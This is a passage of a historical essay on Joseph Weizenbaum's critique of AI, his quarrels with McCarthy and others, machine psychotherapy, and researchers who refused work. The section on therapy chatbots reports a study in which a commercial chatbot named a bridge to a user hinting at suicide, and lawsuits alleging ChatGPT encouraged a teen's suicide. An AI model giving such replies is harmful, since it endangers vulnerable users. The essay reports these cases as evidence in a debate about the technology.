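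Weizenbaum's strongest replies corrected McCarthy's misstatements of his claims. According to McCarthy, Weizenbaum thought researchers should give up on a problem they had not solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum had in fact written that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers can never do something. McCarthy also attributed to him the claim that the Defense Department supported speech recognition in order to snoop on telephone calls, and called it "biased, baseless, false". Weizenbaum had written that the department wanted an automated battlefield. His remark about snooping was a separate prediction that governments and other large organisations would use the technology that way once they had it, and he used McCarthy's adjectives against him in reply.

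Weizenbaum had protested that he set no limit on the intelligence a computer might attain, and McCarthy seems to have listened on this point. In September 1976 Weizenbaum was still complaining that McCarthy would not modify the longer review (Weizenbaum's preferred word was "correct"). But in *Physics Today* McCarthy wrote that Weizenbaum "explicitly puts no limit" on the problem-solving ability of computers, except where the problem requires understanding people, which is close to what the book argues.

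Other corrections were only partly successful. McCarthy thought the book treated certain people and institutions as bad. Weizenbaum answered that he knew of very few bad people, giving Hitler and Himmler as examples, and that he only thought some colleagues were often wrong and sometimes irresponsible when they addressed the public. He then wrote that the Department of Defense was "on the whole bad" and defended putting quotation marks around "Defense", so McCarthy had been right about at least one institution.

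McCarthy and Weizenbaum also argued over Weizenbaum's statement that people who know "who and what they are" do not need to ask how they should act. McCarthy found it menacing because he thought that applying it to a particular case would take a priesthood. Weizenbaum was baffled, since he had meant that nobody needs a priesthood. He was surely right about his own meaning, but he did not address the danger McCarthy saw. Two people can both be certain that they know who they are and still disagree about what to do, and Weizenbaum's statement gives them no reason to listen to each other.

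### Lederberg on predicting danger

Lederberg doubted that anyone can identify dangerous innovations in advance, and he cited history in support. He wrote that people could still argue about the case against Gutenberg, Galileo and Faraday, "not to mention Oppenheimer", who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. His example from computing was speech recognition, which could make wiretapping easier but could also bring relief to office workers. He thought that either outcome would strain social institutions, and that it was still important to warn people about both.

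Lederberg's point is awkward for Weizenbaum, but it does not refute him. Weizenbaum's rule covered projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, so he had already made unpredictability a reason for care. But if hardly anyone can tell in advance which inventions will turn out badly, the rule gives no special reason to single out speech recognition. The point is awkward for McCarthy too. The printing press was concrete in the 1450s, yet someone who carefully weighed its harms and benefits then would have missed most of them.

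Lederberg treated a complex program as an experiment. He expected some programs to grow until they could solve problems that nobody fully understood, and he thought people should trust them only as far as experience justified, however clever the original design. This approach suits programs whose mistakes are small and easy to notice, but it is less suitable for the irreversible changes Weizenbaum had in mind, because people would learn of a mistake too late to undo it.

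Lederberg also questioned whether a mechanical picture of human beings leads to cruelty. The most savage tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, had never doubted that life contains some special force, and they believed that one people or creed had more than its share of it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that atrocities depend on seeing people as machines. But Lederberg was too generous to his own profession when he said that those who study the mechanisms of life are the least likely to sacrifice other people to an ideology. Many biologists of the early twentieth century had supported the compulsory sterilisation of people they considered unfit.

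Weizenbaum had a more productive exchange with Lederberg than with McCarthy. They already agreed on an important point, since Lederberg thought that compassion and judgement depend on a lifetime of having been human, which would leave many matters to people alone. In the version of his review that he circulated in March, Lederberg had added that those who deify machines "deserve the human sacrifices" that may follow. Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book reviews*, told Buchanan that he had changed one sentence after Weizenbaum pointed out a reading he had not intended. This was very probably the sentence about human sacrifices, which Weizenbaum, a refugee from Nazi Germany, could hardly have read calmly. In the revised review, Lederberg instead warned that giving up human responsibility for moral decisions could "once again ignite the holocaust". Weizenbaum then withdrew his response to the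 earlier version. The *New York Times* had accepted the review but, as far as Lederberg knew, never printed it.

### The tone of the book and the choice of reviewer

Benjamin Kuipers, then a doctoral student in artificial intelligence at MIT, thought that the book raised important concerns but that its "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against researchers distracted readers from its more valuable abstract points. The exchange with McCarthy supports his view. Weizenbaum spent much of his reply on who had insulted whom, and by September he could not find the time to answer Buchanan, whose criticisms were better. McCarthy was as much to blame, since he brought up the new left and the tenure disputes. But Weizenbaum had chosen the book's tone, and a researcher who has just read that colleagues' projects are obscene will probably not consider the argument about irreversible commitments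 with an open mind.

Daniel Greenberger, a physicist at the City College of New York, objected to *Physics Today*'s choice of McCarthy as reviewer. In *Book-review complaint*, a letter the magazine printed in May 1977, Greenberger (1977) compared the choice to "letting the wolf tend the sheep", since the book severely criticised McCarthy's work. He granted that McCarthy had every right to be angry and defend himself. But he thought readers of a review section were entitled to a knowledgeable reviewer with no stake in the matter, after which both sides could have their say.

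He was right about the procedure. The review does not mention that the laboratory named under McCarthy's signature had housed a psychotherapy program, and physicists could not be expected to know this. But disinterested experts were scarce. Lederberg had helped start DENDRAL, a chemistry program developed at Stanford, and Buchanan worked on it. Greenberger was an admirer who called the book "profound and seminal".

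In his letter he also argued that artificial intelligence researchers begin by denying that people have any qualities a computer cannot model, and then dismiss every counterexample because, they say, no such qualities exist. No facts could disprove such a system, he wrote, so it was "merely sophisticated magic". This may describe some of the field's slogans, but it is unfair to the research. A program that is supposed to translate Russian or play chess can fail publicly, and Lederberg had pointed out that the confident forecasts of the 1950s were wrong.

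Greenberger noted that the book had admirers outside computing, with rave reviews in the *New York Review of Books* and other influential journals that did not normally cover technical subjects, and recommendations from Mumford and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Mumford's support was no surprise, since so much of the book agreed with him. Their approval brought Weizenbaum readers whom no computer scientist could have reached, but few of those readers could tell him where he had misjudged the machines. Not every reader from the humanities has admired the book. The historian Philipp Sarasin, who reread it for a German journal, found it backward-looking, sweeping and contradictory (Sarasin, 2022).

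## What his refusal changed, and other researchers who refused work

After the book came out, Weizenbaum kept his post at MIT until he retired in 1988. He seems to have gradually stopped doing technical research without announcing it. Two obituaries, The Independent's *Professor Joseph Weizenbaum* and MIT News' *Joseph Weizenbaum, professor emeritus of computer science, 85*, mention no program of his later than ELIZA. The Independent's obituary describes him after 1976 as a critic and sought-after public speaker.

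He went on working at an institution whose research he condemned. His daughter Miriam recalls, in Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, that he called MIT "essentially a branch of the Defense Department". In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview he gave MIT's newspaper while a member of its Laboratory for Computer Science, he said that military money had directly or indirectly paid for most computer research since the war. His refusal covered what he would build but did not extend to the university that paid him. Some readers will find that inconsistent, though he had written in the book that a teacher teaches more by his conduct than by what he puts on the blackboard, and he could hardly teach MIT's students that way from outside.

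The interview also casts doubt on the usual story that ELIZA made him a critic. When ben-Aaron asked whether he had worried about social effects while designing the Bank of America's system in the 1950s, he answered, "Not in the slightest." He said the problems were hard and solving them was fun. He later decided that the system had let the banks keep their structure when the growing number of cheques might have forced them to decentralise. He dated his doubts to his first decade at MIT, during the civil rights movement and the Vietnam War, and said he could not sit by while his university behaved as German academics had under Hitler. He did not mention ELIZA in this answer. His politics probably mattered at least as much as his secretary's request or the quarrel with Colby.

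### Schools, disarmament and a kitten

According to MIT News, by the early 1980s Weizenbaum was attacking the push for "computer literacy", which he called "mass hysteria" and blamed on manufacturers. He told ben-Aaron that schools should first ask why a child cannot read. He said the child might be hungry, and a room full of computers would let adults feel they were helping without finding out the reason. He did not object to research on computer-aided teaching, but he did not want whole generations of pupils used as experimental subjects.

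He also campaigned for disarmament. Fuchs-Kittowski, who taught at Humboldt University in East Berlin, held a seminar with him there on the book's themes a week after the Soviet war in Afghanistan began. Weizenbaum told the vice-chancellor that he had come as an American patriot who thought the arms race was ruining his country's economy. Soon afterwards he spoke to more than a thousand people in a Zurich church. Fuchs-Kittowski credits another of Weizenbaum's talks with making the World Council of Churches take disarmament seriously for the first time. That is hard to believe, since the Council had been making statements about nuclear weapons for decades.

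Fuchs-Kittowski and Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, both say that Weizenbaum co-founded Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) and its German counterpart. CPSR was an American group that campaigned against the military's growing reliance on computers. His fullest call for refusal appeared in CPSR's bulletin in 1986 and in the trade magazine *Computers and People* in 1987.

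In the article he described a doctoral student who wanted to build a talking computer game. A child would tell the computer that the bear should say "thank you" when someone gives him something, and would then ask the kitten to give its ball to the bear. The kitten would throw the ball and the bear would thank it. Weizenbaum compared this with a system that the American military was then paying researchers to develop, a "pilot's associate" that would take spoken orders in a fighter plane. In his example, the pilot tells the system to destroy any tanks it sees and not to bother him about it. The technical problem was much the same, since both programs had to turn a spoken instruction into an action.

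Weizenbaum granted that the student might never have heard of the military programme, but he thought charming examples kept researchers from asking what their work was for. The student's case is effective because the student is not doing anything wicked, but it proves less than Weizenbaum wanted because the same research could also end up in a children's game.

### The quarrel over *The Fifth Generation*

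In October 1983 Weizenbaum reviewed *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books. In the book, McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded two artificial intelligence companies, described a Japanese plan to build machines that could reason and understand speech. They wanted the United States to start its own project on the scale of the moon landing. They promised "other compelling reasons" besides defence but, by Weizenbaum's account, gave none in the next forty pages. He wrote that people should know what their work will finally be used for, and that students in the artificial intelligence laboratories would very probably find that theirs was for military use.

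He also objected to the book's "geriatric robot", which would bathe old people, wheel them into the sun and never tire of their stories. He said its makers would be programming it to lie to old people, since it would claim to enjoy stories it could not enjoy. This resembled his complaint about Colby's program, which also used a machine in place of a human listener.

Weizenbaum weakened the review with its opening. He quoted a passage about how intellectuals would soon depend on the computer, left out the computer, and suggested that a reader who filled the gap with "national socialism" might think Goebbels had written it. That December the magazine printed an exchange between Weizenbaum and the two authors, Feigenbaum and McCorduck, who answered that anyone could make the same substitution with "reading and writing", which have also supported a great deal of wickedness. It was a good reply,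 and Weizenbaum did not address it. They added that the robot was an obvious joke, and that Weizenbaum's friends in computer science were bored after hearing the same attack for a decade.

Weizenbaum replied that even machines invented as a joke can and will be built. He was at least partly right about this one. New York State has supplied hundreds of older people with ElliQ, a tabletop companion that can talk with them but cannot bathe them. He had also predicted in the review that the Japanese would produce good hardware but nothing radically ahead of American designs, and their project ended in 1992 without the machines it had promised. He was wrong about the longer run, calling it "absurd" to expect machines to handle the whole range of problems people apply their minds to. The language models of 2026 already handle much of that range, and in 1976 he had himself declined to set a limit.

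### Machine psychotherapy after ELIZA

Smithsonian magazine quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's 1975 prediction that people would talk to a computer psychotherapist in rows of booths, like telephone booths, for a few dollars a session. He was mostly right, but instead of using booths, many people now discuss their troubles with general-purpose chatbots on their phones. When ChatGPT gained a voice in 2023, one of OpenAI's safety leaders wrote that she had felt "heard & warm" while talking to it about stress, though she knew, as Weizenbaum's secretary had, that it was a program. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* quotes her adding that she had never tried therapy but "this is probably it?"

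In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 the program for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Depression scores fell by about 6.1 points on average in the Therabot group and by 2.6 in the waiting-list group. Anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms also improved more with Therabot. Participants used it for more than six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

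Because the trial compared the program with a waiting list, it tested Colby's claim that a program is better than no therapist, and on that he was right. A few weeks of better symptom scores do not settle Weizenbaum's doubts about a broader kind of cure, and the trial did not test his prediction about how patients would come to see themselves. It did provide the kind of evidence Lederberg wanted when he asked for experiments on whether such programs help. McCarthy's condition that the treatment should cure people now looks achievable for some patients, at least for their symptoms.

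But the Dartmouth researchers had staff who read the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed at risk or the program gave improper advice. Most chatbot users have nobody doing that. In a 2025 study led from Stanford, Jared Moore and colleagues drew up standards from guidelines for human therapists and tested chatbots with messages that suggested delusions, suicidal thoughts and other serious symptoms. In one test, a commercial therapy chatbot expressed sympathy and then named a bridge when a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York.

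In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and other families have brought similar cases. These lawsuits mostly concern general-purpose chatbots, so they are weak evidence about a supervised program like Therabot. They do count against McCarthy's advice to wait until the question was concrete, because by the time the public had a particular product to judge, millions of people were already confiding in it.

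Weizenbaum correctly predicted how readily people would confide in machines. But the harm he expected was a gradual change in how a whole culture thinks of human beings. The lawsuits concern a more ordinary harm, in which a product allegedly gave dangerous replies to someone in danger. McCarthy's cost-benefit test can handle that kind of harm without any theory of what it means to be human.

### Speech recognition in use

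Weizenbaum's worry about the cost of speech recognition is out of date. Doctors now use it to write notes, and anyone with a phone can dictate a message. It provides live captions for deaf people and lets people who cannot use their hands control a computer. In 1985 he told ben-Aaron, with heavy sarcasm, about a colleague who had suggested in print that a military computing programme might lead to television sets that change channels by voice, which are now common. His better point was that people who want a civilian product should pay for research on that product rather than wait for it to emerge as a by-product of a weapons programme.

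He was right about surveillance too. The National Security Agency (NSA) was still using people to transcribe foreign speech in 1977, and one of its staff complained in its internal magazine, *Cryptolog* (1977), that managers treated these transcribers as near-automatons although the process depended on them. The same issue carried a long and fairly sympathetic review of *Computer Power and Human Reason*. The reviewer reported Weizenbaum's objection that speech recognition would make wiretapping easier, but did not comment on it. The review's lessons for the agency's staff were to understand their programs, keep control of them and put human goals first, and it did not discuss whether the agency should be listening.

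The need for human transcribers supports Weizenbaum's belief that labour limited what governments could do with telephone calls. In 2015 Dan Froomkin reported in *The Intercept* that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, described programs that turned speech into rough text so that analysts could search calls by keyword. Some American prisons have also bought software that transcribes prisoners' calls and flags suspicious words.

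Lederberg's view of speech recognition has held up best, because he expected both the harm and the benefit. McCarthy was too dismissive of the warning about snooping. But Weizenbaum wanted the work to stop unless its supporters could show a pressing need, and his account of the benefits left out most of the people who have gained from it. A deaf person who follows a meeting by automatic captions has a fairly pressing need, and would have gone without them if others had shared his caution.

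### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Other people built both technologies without Weizenbaum, which seems to confirm the most common argument against refusing, that the work will happen anyway and a researcher who declines it gives up a job and changes nothing. Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron that this reasoning could serve as "a license to do anything at all", since a murderer could use the same excuse. In Computers and People he gave the milder example of stealing a sleeping drunk's money before another thief does.

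These examples work because murder and theft are wrong whoever does them, but speech recognition is not like that. If a project is wrong only because of its consequences, and an equally able colleague will take the job next week, refusing changes those consequences little. The refuser may also have lost a chance to make the result safer. To answer this, Weizenbaum needed to show either that taking part is wrong in itself or that refusing changes something, and he tried both.

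In his argument about taking part, Weizenbaum asked researchers to find out the end use of their work and then imagine carrying it out themselves. Somebody who could not bring herself to fire a missile should think hard about writing the program that aims it. The great advantage of this test is that it does not depend on what anyone else does. But Weizenbaum also claimed "virtual certainty" that the military would use every scientific result it could. If so, a researcher would have to imagine killing people whatever she worked on, and she could not use the test to decide which work to refuse. He also granted that a country needs armed forces as a city needs a fire department, so some military work must be acceptable, but he did not say which.

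Weizenbaum wrote that effectiveness comes in degrees. A strike by every scientist in weapons research would be effective, but so would encouraging people who already had doubts or putting the subject on the public agenda. "Courage, like fear, is catching!" he wrote. He ended by saying that each person must believe "it cannot be done without me". That is false for nearly every researcher, which is awkward in an article that praises simple truths. He should have made a more modest claim. Replacements are not always immediate or equally good, so someone with rare skills can sometimes delay a project, and many people refusing together can make it slower and more expensive.

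Weizenbaum pointed to medicine as an example of collective refusal. He told ben-Aaron that most American medical researchers would refuse to work on germ warfare, even if promised useful antitoxins as a by-product. He was too optimistic about professional conscience. The United States had found enough biologists and doctors to staff a germ-warfare programme until 1969, when President Nixon ended it. An international treaty banning such weapons followed. A profession's disapproval can help bring about a ban, but it had not stopped the American programme.

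In the mid-1980s, several thousand physicists and computer scientists signed a pledge to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The pledge showed Congress and the public how many experts objected, but other researchers were still willing to work on the programme.

Weizenbaum had limited success in persuading his own colleagues. He said in 1985 that progress in the field might be somewhat slower if concern were widespread among young computer scientists. According to The New Republic, he arguably failed to reawaken his peers' ethical imagination. He did better with people who study the effects of technology. In Smithsonian magazine, Herbert Lin of Stanford, who works on the impact of emerging technologies, calls him a key influence. INSEIT, a society for the ethics of information technology, named a prize after him,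 and its *Weizenbaum Award* page credits his work of the 1970s with helping to shape the field.

Later in life he also stopped arguing with enthusiasts about what machines can do. He told Pörksen that such arguments were "a losing game", because they only spurred the enthusiasts on to new developments that might be equally undesirable.

### Wiener, Parnas and two recent resignations

Norbert Wiener had faced the argument that someone else would do the work anyway thirty years before Weizenbaum's book. A researcher working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a report he had written during the war. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his letter in January 1947 under the title "A Scientist Rebels". He wrote that such missiles could only serve to kill civilians indiscriminately, and that he would publish nothing more that might do damage in the hands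 of "irresponsible militarists". He admitted that the man could get the report some other way, so he did not expect to stop anything, but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral question in public. Wiener stayed at MIT, and missile development continued without his help.

David Parnas, a software engineer, resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative on its computing. The panel paid a thousand dollars a day. Parnas had worked with the US Navy for years and did not object to military research. He left because he thought nobody could trust the software, which would have to work the first time in a nuclear war that nobody could rehearse. He published his reasons in short essays that other engineers could check and dispute.

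Parnas's case differs from moral refusal in Weizenbaum's sense. Proof that the software could work would have removed Parnas's main objection, whereas Weizenbaum objected to some projects all the more because they might work. Parnas probably had more influence on the public debate, because even politicians who didn't care about his conscience had to consider whether the shield would work. The government never built the shield, but the physics, the cost and the end of the Cold War all contributed to that.

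CPSR gave Parnas and Weizenbaum an award named after Wiener. SSIT, an engineering society concerned with the social effects of technology, lists Parnas as the winner in 1987 and Weizenbaum in 1988.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She explained in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs. She thought advertising based on those disclosures could manipulate users in ways that nobody yet knew how to prevent. OpenAI went ahead with the test. Like Weizenbaum, she was concerned about how much people will tell a machine, but she did not object to the conversations and proposed other ways to pay for them.

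The following month Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned over the company's agreement to supply the Pentagon. She accepted that AI had a role in national security but objected that the company had not deliberated enough about surveillance of Americans without court oversight, or about weapons that kill without human authorisation. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and did not withdraw from it.
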